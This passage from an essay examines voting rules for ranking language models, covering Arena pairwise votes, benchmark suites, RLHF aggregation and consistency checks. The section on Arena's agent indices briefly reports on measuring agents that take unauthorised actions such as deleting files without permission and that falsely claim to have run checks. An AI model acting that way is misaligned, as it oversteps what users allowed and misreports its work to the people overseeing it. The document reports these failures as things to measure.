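They set *k* to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for related ones. The estimates were 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes in one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. With a *k* of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 70 per cent becomes 76 per cent. Llama 3 70B, for example, beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 per cent of decisive votes, more than the 60.3 per cent implied by their results against shared opponents.

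Related models also tied more often, in 44 per cent of votes compared with 35 per cent for unrelated models. When voters did prefer one of two related models, they agreed more about which was better. This is probably because related models share most of their strengths and weaknesses, which leaves fewer differences that are matters of taste.

Counting ties as half a win for each side, as Arena does, lowers the factor for versions from 1.37 to 1.19. A set of votes from 2025 showed effects in the same direction but was too small to confirm each factor separately.

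Correcting for the effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard, but it matters more to someone deciding whether to replace one version of a model with another. Bradley–Terry scores implied that yi-large-preview had a 55 per cent chance of beating yi-large, yet it won 65 per cent of the 229 decisive votes between them. When there are enough direct votes between two models, they are better evidence for this decision than the difference between the models' scores.

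Votes on pairs can't show what happens when a near-copy joins a larger set of options, as in the bus example. Bakshi and colleagues therefore had language-model judges choose among three answers. When all prompts were pooled, a near-copy took votes mostly from the option it resembled, contrary to Luce's axiom. Within single prompts, the pattern was clear for only two of the four judges. Part of the pooled effect may come from the choice of prompts, since near-copies tend to do well on the same ones.

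### A lead of two votes

Removing a few votes can also change the winner, even when the rule stays the same. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, kept Bradley–Terry and looked for the most influential votes. Removing 2 of 57,477 Arena votes was enough to change the top model. On MT-bench, a set of conversations judged by experts, it took 92 of 3,355 votes, a share almost 800 times as large.

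Better judges may explain some of this difference, but a simpler explanation is that MT-bench compared only six models of very unequal quality, whereas the best models on Arena are close together. The number of votes needed to change the winner depends mainly on the size of the lead.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues dropped five votes from an Arena dataset of the same size, which was more than necessary if both groups fitted the same model. A lead this small is best read as a tie, and replacing Bradley–Terry with another rule would not make it strong evidence.

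### When right-or-wrong answers make the rules agree

The choice of rule hardly mattered when Hariri and colleagues ranked 20 reasoning models on four mathematics benchmarks, asking each question many times. When they used all the trials, between 19 and 34 ranking methods gave exactly the same order, depending on the benchmark.

Much of this agreement follows from arithmetic. Each question can be treated as a ballot on which every correct model ties for first and every other model ties for last. Model X beats model Y on the questions that only X gets right and loses on those that only Y gets right. Questions that both get right add equally to both models' totals, so X's margin over Y is X's number of correct answers minus Y's.

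Majorities always follow the order of accuracy, so they cannot form a cycle. Copeland, Kemeny–Young and Borda all return that order, with ties only between equally accurate models. Under Borda, if *R* of *m* models answer a question correctly, each of them beats *m* − *R* models and ties with *R* − 1. If a tie counts as half a win, a correct answer earns *m*/2 more points than a wrong one, however hard the question is. With 20 models, the difference is 10 points.

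The agreement can break down in several ways. Bradley–Terry can depart from accuracy if the analyst drops ties, as Hariri and colleagues note. A method that gives hard questions more weight can put a model with fewer correct answers first. The methods can also differ if the analyst combines the trials on each question into a success rate and then ranks the models by that rate. A question's ballot then has many levels instead of two, and cycles become possible. Suppose three models have these success rates:

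| Question | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 10% | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 20% | 60% |

X beats Y on two questions, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two. Copeland and Borda tie all three models, but X and Z each have an average success rate of 50 per cent, while Y has 43 per cent.

Luck affects scores more when there are few trials. If a model has a 60 per cent chance of answering each of 30 questions correctly, its score has a standard error of 9 percentage points after one trial per question and about 1 point after 64. Two similar models can easily swap places after one trial, but accuracy, Borda, Copeland and Kemeny–Young will all make the same swap. One trial also allows only 31 possible scores, so exact ties are common among 20 models, and methods can return different orders just because they break ties differently.

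### Benchmark suites as elections

Designers of benchmark suites usually rank models by their average score across tasks. In 2022, two groups proposed treating the tasks as voters instead. *What Are the Best Systems?*, by Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, turned each task's scores into a ranking and combined the rankings with a Borda-based method. On several language benchmarks, this led to different conclusions than averaging about which systems were best. *Vote'n'Rank*, by Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, applied a range of voting rules, including Borda and Copeland, to benchmark results.

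The main argument for ranks is that scores on different tasks may not share a scale. One task might measure the percentage of correct answers and another the seconds taken, and averaging these makes little sense. Even when all scores are percentages, a single task with widely spread scores can dominate the average. If X leads Y by 70–69 on two tasks and trails 20–60 on a third, Y has the higher average but X wins on most tasks. Averaging is more sensible if the one-point leads are noise, since ranking counts each of them as much as the 40-point loss.

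Arrow's theorem applies to suites that use only the tasks' rankings. A dictator would be a task that always determines the overall order, and a violation of IIA would mean that a new model could reverse two existing ones. Averaging raw scores avoids the problem because a model's score doesn't depend on which others took the test. But if the designers rescale each task so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0, the problem returns:

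| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Rescaled average without W | Rescaled average with W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 50 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Y | 70 | 56 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Z | 70 | 40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| W | 30 | 50 | – | 0.31 |

Adding W, the weakest model, moves Y ahead of X. W's poor result on the first task stretches that task's scale, so X's 10-point lead there counts for much less. Designers can prevent this by fixing the ends of each scale before they see the results.

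Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues argue in *Beyond Arrow* (2026) that Arrow's theorem often depends on unusual combinations of rankings. They prove that well-behaved collective rankings exist if the individual rankings have enough structure, for example if they fit the single line that Black described. This could apply to a suite whose models range from small and fast to large and accurate, with each task favouring one point on that range. A suite's designers can check its results for such structure.

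The list of tasks can matter even more than the rule. Suppose the 13 ballots are 13 tasks, and the five DABC ballots come from five very similar coding tests. If the designers merge these tests into one, C comes first on five of the remaining nine ballots, and Borda, Copeland and Kemeny–Young all return CBDA. None of these three rules puts C first on the full 13 ballots. Tasks don't have the equal claim to be counted that voters in a political election usually have, so someone has to decide how much weight each kind of task gets.

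Gao and colleagues chose Kemeny–Young for its agreement with human rankings, though on weak evidence. This criterion is not neutral, because it depends on how the researchers combined the human judgements, which is itself a choice of rule. Borda-like scoring is open to strategic voting when the voters are people or companies with a stake in the outcome.

### Arena's agent indices

Arena has moved away from pairwise votes in evaluating agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using tools. On 8 October 2026 it introduced the Arena Alignment Index, which it describes as a comparison of 27 models over 90,000 real agent sessions. The index measures unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. These failures include deleting files without permission and claiming to have made checks that never took place. The index therefore combines measurements of agents' behaviour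 rather than people's preferences between models.

Arena had made the same change in June, when it launched its general ranking of agents. Arena (2026) originally assigned models to sessions at random and recorded five signals, such as whether the user approved the result and whether the agent tried to use a tool that didn't exist. For each signal, it estimated how much better or worse sessions went with a given model than with a model drawn at random, then averaged the five estimates. Some of these signals are people's opinions, but nobody compares two agents side by side.

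This method doesn't have Borda's problem with irrelevant options. Removing a third model changes the baseline by the same amount for every model, so the difference between the other two stays the same apart from sampling error. As with any average of scores, though, a signal on which models differ widely has more influence than one on which they are nearly equal, unless the designers rescale the signals.

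The definition of a signal can also change the ranking. Arena's steerability score originally counted only whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. Suppose one agent makes 4 mistakes in 100 turns and fixes 2, while another makes 40 in 100 turns and fixes 30. The second would have scored higher, at 75 per cent against 50, despite making ten times as many mistakes. In September 2026 Arena began scoring every turn it could judge, so avoiding mistakes now counts too. In October it made a similar change to its measure of command-line errors, and many models changed rank as a result.

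Scores from these newer rankings need to be read differently from Arena's older ones. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), based on more than a million agent sessions, put its leading model at 1,487 on 22 November, 107 points ahead of the second. On the Elo scale, that lead would mean winning 65 per cent of direct comparisons, but an index built from measurements of separate sessions can't be read that way unless someone has checked it against direct comparisons.

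## Choosing a rule and testing whether the choice matters

Anyone who publishes a leaderboard or trains a reward model has to pick a rule, even if only by accepting the software's default. There are two main ways to justify the choice.

The statistical approach treats ballots as noisy reports of one true order, so the noise model determines the rule. For example, Mallows noise leads to the Kemeny–Young rule.

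The axiomatic approach suits ballots that express real disagreement, because there is then no true order to find. The choice of rule depends on which properties the group is willing to give up. A group that insists on electing Condorcet winners must reject Borda, and one that insists on reinforcement must reject Copeland.

Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which any of the three options can win, depending on the rule. Four voters rank the options XYZ, four XZY, nine YZX, four ZXY and two ZYX. Borda returns ZYX. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, returns XYZ. Ranked Pairs, which here drops the narrowest majority in the cycle, returns YZX, as does Kemeny–Young. YZX is the best estimate if the ballots are noisy copies of one order and the noise follows the Mallows model, but the model gives no reason to prefer YZX if the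 voters want different things.

Both approaches can leave the choice open. Berker and colleagues point out that several rules may satisfy the chosen properties, so picking one is somewhat arbitrary. A noise model may be wrong.

### Whether annotators disagree about facts or values

Ge and colleagues argue that fitting a reward model by maximum likelihood belongs to the statistical tradition, because it estimates one truth behind everyone's choices. They say the axiomatic approach may suit alignment better, because people with different values or priorities can legitimately disagree. Conitzer and colleagues add that an explicit voting rule is likely to make the system fairer and more widely accepted.

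This argument is convincing for questions such as how a chatbot should discuss abortion or how blunt it should be. It is much weaker when annotators check whether a program runs, a citation exists or a sum is correct. Conitzer and colleagues themselves cite research on "epistemic democracy", which uses votes to settle questions of fact. For such questions, developers can test each rule against known answers and keep the most accurate one.

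Neither paper measures how much of the disagreement in real preference data comes from values. Developers could investigate this by asking the same people the same questions again. If everyone were reporting one truth with independent errors, two people would contradict each other about as often as one person contradicts their own earlier answer. If two people contradict each other much more often, some of the difference between them is stable. That difference could still come from a misunderstanding, such as an annotator consistently misreading the guidelines, so developers would also need to ask people for their reasons.

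*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* points out that an election has fixed voters and candidates, whereas a reward model has to generalise from a sample of people and answers. The paper therefore separates the problem of combining people's preferences from that of generalising from them, and says that RLHF research has concentrated almost entirely on generalisation.

The paper rewrites several properties to cover unseen answers and unseen people. In its version of unanimity, if everyone in the population values one answer more than another by at least a set amount, the reward model must do so too. Its version of the Condorcet property is less faithful because it uses the average strength of preference instead of a majority. If 60 per cent of people prefer X by one point and 40 per cent prefer Y by two, the average favours Y. Using the average may be reasonable, but it requires comparing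 strengths of preference between people, which majority voting avoids.

These differences are a good reason not to apply election theorems directly to preference training. They matter much less for a leaderboard, where the list of models is known and every judge can often rank all of them.

### Picking the most consistent rule

Berker and colleagues propose letting the ballots choose the rule. Their method, Aggregation by Consistency, starts with a list of acceptable rules:

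1. Assign each voter at random to one of two groups.
2. Apply every rule on the list to each group separately.
3. For each rule, measure the Kendall distance between its two rankings, counting a pair as half a disagreement if either ranking ties it.
4. Repeat with new random splits, and pick the rule with the lowest average distance.

In one of their examples, three equal groups of voters rank the options XYZ, XZY and YZX. X has twice as many first places as Y, and Z has none, so in a large electorate plurality voting returns XYZ for both halves of almost every split. Another possible rule ranks options by how few voters put them last. All three options have the same number of last places overall, so if X has more last places than Y in one half, it must have fewer in the other. This rule therefore either ranks a pair in opposite orders in the two halves or ties it in both, and the method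 picks plurality.

The idea works well when a true order exists. Berker and colleagues simulated 50 elections from a Mallows model and 50 from a Plackett–Luce model, each with 100 voters who each ranked only ten of 100 options. In both cases, the maximum-likelihood rule for the model that produced the ballots (Kemeny–Young for Mallows) had the smallest distance between halves and came closest to the true order.

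The results on real data are harder to interpret. One test used reviewers' scores for 119 telescope-time proposals. The two halves disagreed on 36.4 per cent of pairs when the researchers averaged the scores, 37.1 per cent when they used the median, 40.9 per cent with the highest score and 44.4 per cent with the lowest. Random rankings would disagree on 50 per cent. The greater disagreement with the highest and lowest scores is a good reason not to rank proposals by a single reviewer's score, but the difference between the average and the median is too small to matter much.

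In another test, on two sets of more than 1,600 proposals for a radio telescope, Kemeny–Young was notably less consistent than Borda and Plackett–Luce. However, the researchers stopped each Kemeny search after 15 minutes and used the best ranking found by then, so the result reflects the limited search more than the exact rule.

### Consistent but wrong

A rule can be perfectly consistent and still useless, such as one that always returns ABCD regardless of the ballots. Berker and colleagues exclude that rule by requiring rules to treat all options alike. They also count ties as half disagreements, so a rule that always declares a complete tie scores no better than random rankings.

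These safeguards are not enough by themselves, because a rule that reverses the Borda ranking also treats all options alike and is exactly as consistent as Borda. Someone has to exclude it from the list of acceptable rules, for example by requiring the Pareto property. If every rule on the list places Condorcet winners first or respects unanimous ballots, the method does so too. But it does not preserve every property, because moving an option up on some ballots can change which rule the method picks, and the new rule may rank that option lower. In simulations with ten or more options, such failures occurred less than 5 per cent of the time for all but one kind of electorate.

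Berker and colleagues compare their method to the standard statistical idea that the best unbiased estimate is the one that varies least between samples. But treating options alike does not make a rule unbiased in this sense. If most reviewers favour famous applicants, both halves of a split will share that bias. A rule that ignores a large minority can also give the same answer every time.

With many voters, consistency may not separate the rules. If 13,000 people vote in the same proportions as the 13, Borda and Kemeny–Young still elect different winners, but each returns the same ranking for both halves of almost every split. Both have an average distance close to zero, so the method has almost no basis for choosing between them. It does reject Copeland, but only because it counts each of Copeland's two tied pairs as half a disagreement.

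This also happens in real elections. In 21 of the 25 local US elections that Berker and colleagues report, at least one rule had no disagreement across ten splits. They left out ten other elections because no rule had any disagreement. The method is therefore most useful when ballots are few or incomplete and sampling error is the main concern. With a large, divided electorate, someone still has to choose between the rules' properties.

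### Counting cycles

A different check looks at the comparisons before any rule combines them. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a measure from 1940 called the coefficient of consistency, or ζ. It counts how many sets of three options form a cycle. In a set without a cycle, exactly one option beats both of the others. If option X has *s*(X) wins, it therefore comes top in *s*(X)(*s*(X) − 1)/2 such sets. Adding these up over all *m* options and subtracting from the total number of sets gives the number of cycles:

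*T* = *m*(*m* − 1)(*m* − 2)/6 − Σ *s*(X)(*s*(X) − 1)/2.

Then ζ = 1 − *T*/*T*max, where *T*max is the largest possible number of cycles. *T*max is *m*(*m*² − 4)/24 for an even number of options and *m*(*m*² − 1)/24 for an odd number. A ζ of 1 means there are no cycles, and deciding each pair by coin toss gives a ζ near 0 for long lists.

Pokharel and colleagues asked three small language models to compare people applying for homelessness services and patients arriving at an emergency department. ζ ranged from about 0.79 to 0.93, meaning that roughly 2 to 5 per cent of the sets of three formed cycles, against 25 per cent for coin tosses. Llama's comparisons contained the fewest cycles in all four datasets, while Qwen's final rankings changed least between two runs. This supports the advice to check both cycles and stability, but on two datasets Qwen's lead in stability was less than 0.003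 on Kendall's correlation, far too small to matter.

The two checks measure different things. A judge that always gives the same cyclic answers has a low ζ but produces the same ranking every time. The ranking can also change despite a high ζ if too few pairs have been compared. In a simulation with 30 options and a ζ of about 0.86, rankings from separate random samples of 20 per cent of the comparisons had a correlation of only about 0.55.

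Pokharel and colleagues recommend first comparing every pair in a small subset, and say that if ζ is low, more data won't fix the problem. That is true if the low ζ comes from stable cycles, but not if it comes from random errors. If a judge is right two-thirds of the time on every pair, with independent errors, ζ is about 0.1 for a long list. Taking the majority of nine judgements on each pair raises it to about 0.5. Repeating some comparisons would show whether a judge's inconsistencies are stable or random.

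They also found that the share of cycles stayed roughly constant as they included more cases, whereas it fell in their Bradley–Terry simulations. They conclude that the language models' errors do not follow the Bradley–Terry pattern. But they drew the smaller sets at random from the full one, and three random cases from a random subset are three random cases from the full set. The expected share would therefore be the same at every size for any judge. The constant share does not support their conclusion about Bradley–Terry, but a small random subset is enough to estimate ζ.

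Pokharel and colleagues simulated comparisons among 50 options and ranked the options with Bradley–Terry, Borda and Rank Centrality. Rank Centrality uses a random walk that moves from an option to one that beat it, and ranks options by how often the walk visits them. At any given ζ, the three methods recovered the true order almost equally well. The researchers conclude that data quality matters more than the choice of method.

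That is correct for this kind of data, but the test could hardly have shown anything else about Bradley–Terry and Borda. With one comparison per pair, the two had to agree except where options tied, and Copeland would have agreed as well. The simulated data came from a Bradley–Terry model with one true order, so they contained no real disagreement for the rules to resolve differently.

### A procedure for reporting a ranking

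Anyone reporting a ranking should name the main rule, and the reason for choosing it, before seeing the results. Otherwise it is too easy to pick the rule that gives the preferred winner. After that, five steps would catch most of the problems described so far:

1. **Print the pairwise table.** Give the number of votes on each side, not only percentages, so that readers can calculate other rankings themselves.
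2. **Look for cycles and uneven comparisons.** Mark any pair with few or no votes. If the counts differ a lot, fit Bradley–Terry both with and without equal weight for each pair.
3. **Run one rule from each distinct family.** Borda, Copeland and Kemeny–Young are enough for complete ballots. Mallows and a balanced Bradley–Terry fit would only repeat results from this list.
4. **Resample whole questions or people.** If an LLM judge ranked the same answers five times, keep those five ballots together. If a few people each judged many questions, resample the people too and report the wider range.
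5. **Group options whose order is not settled.** Draw a line between two groups only if every option above it stays ahead of every option below it in, say, 95 per cent of resamples. With 20 models there are 190 pairs, so a stricter limit may be needed to avoid lines that appear by luck.

On the 13 ballots, the comparisons are balanced, but two of the four sets of three options form cycles. Two cycles is the maximum for four options, so ζ is 0. Borda, Copeland and Kemeny–Young agree on the order of only one pair, ranking B above C.

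If the 13 voters are a sample from a larger population, resampling can test how stable the results are. A majority prefers D to A in 99.9 per cent of resamples of 13 voters, while the 8–5 majorities hold in 81 per cent and the 7–6 majorities in 61 per cent. If Borda is the main rule, D stays above A in only 87 per cent of resamples, because the Borda order also depends on the votes about B and C. D stays above B in just over half. No line dividing the ranking into groups passes the 95 per cent test, so the report should put all four options in one group and mention the 11–2 vote for D over A separately.

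If the 13 voters are instead a whole committee, there is no larger population to estimate, so resampling does not help them decide. They have counted everyone's votes correctly and still have a cycle, so they need a rule they agreed on before voting.
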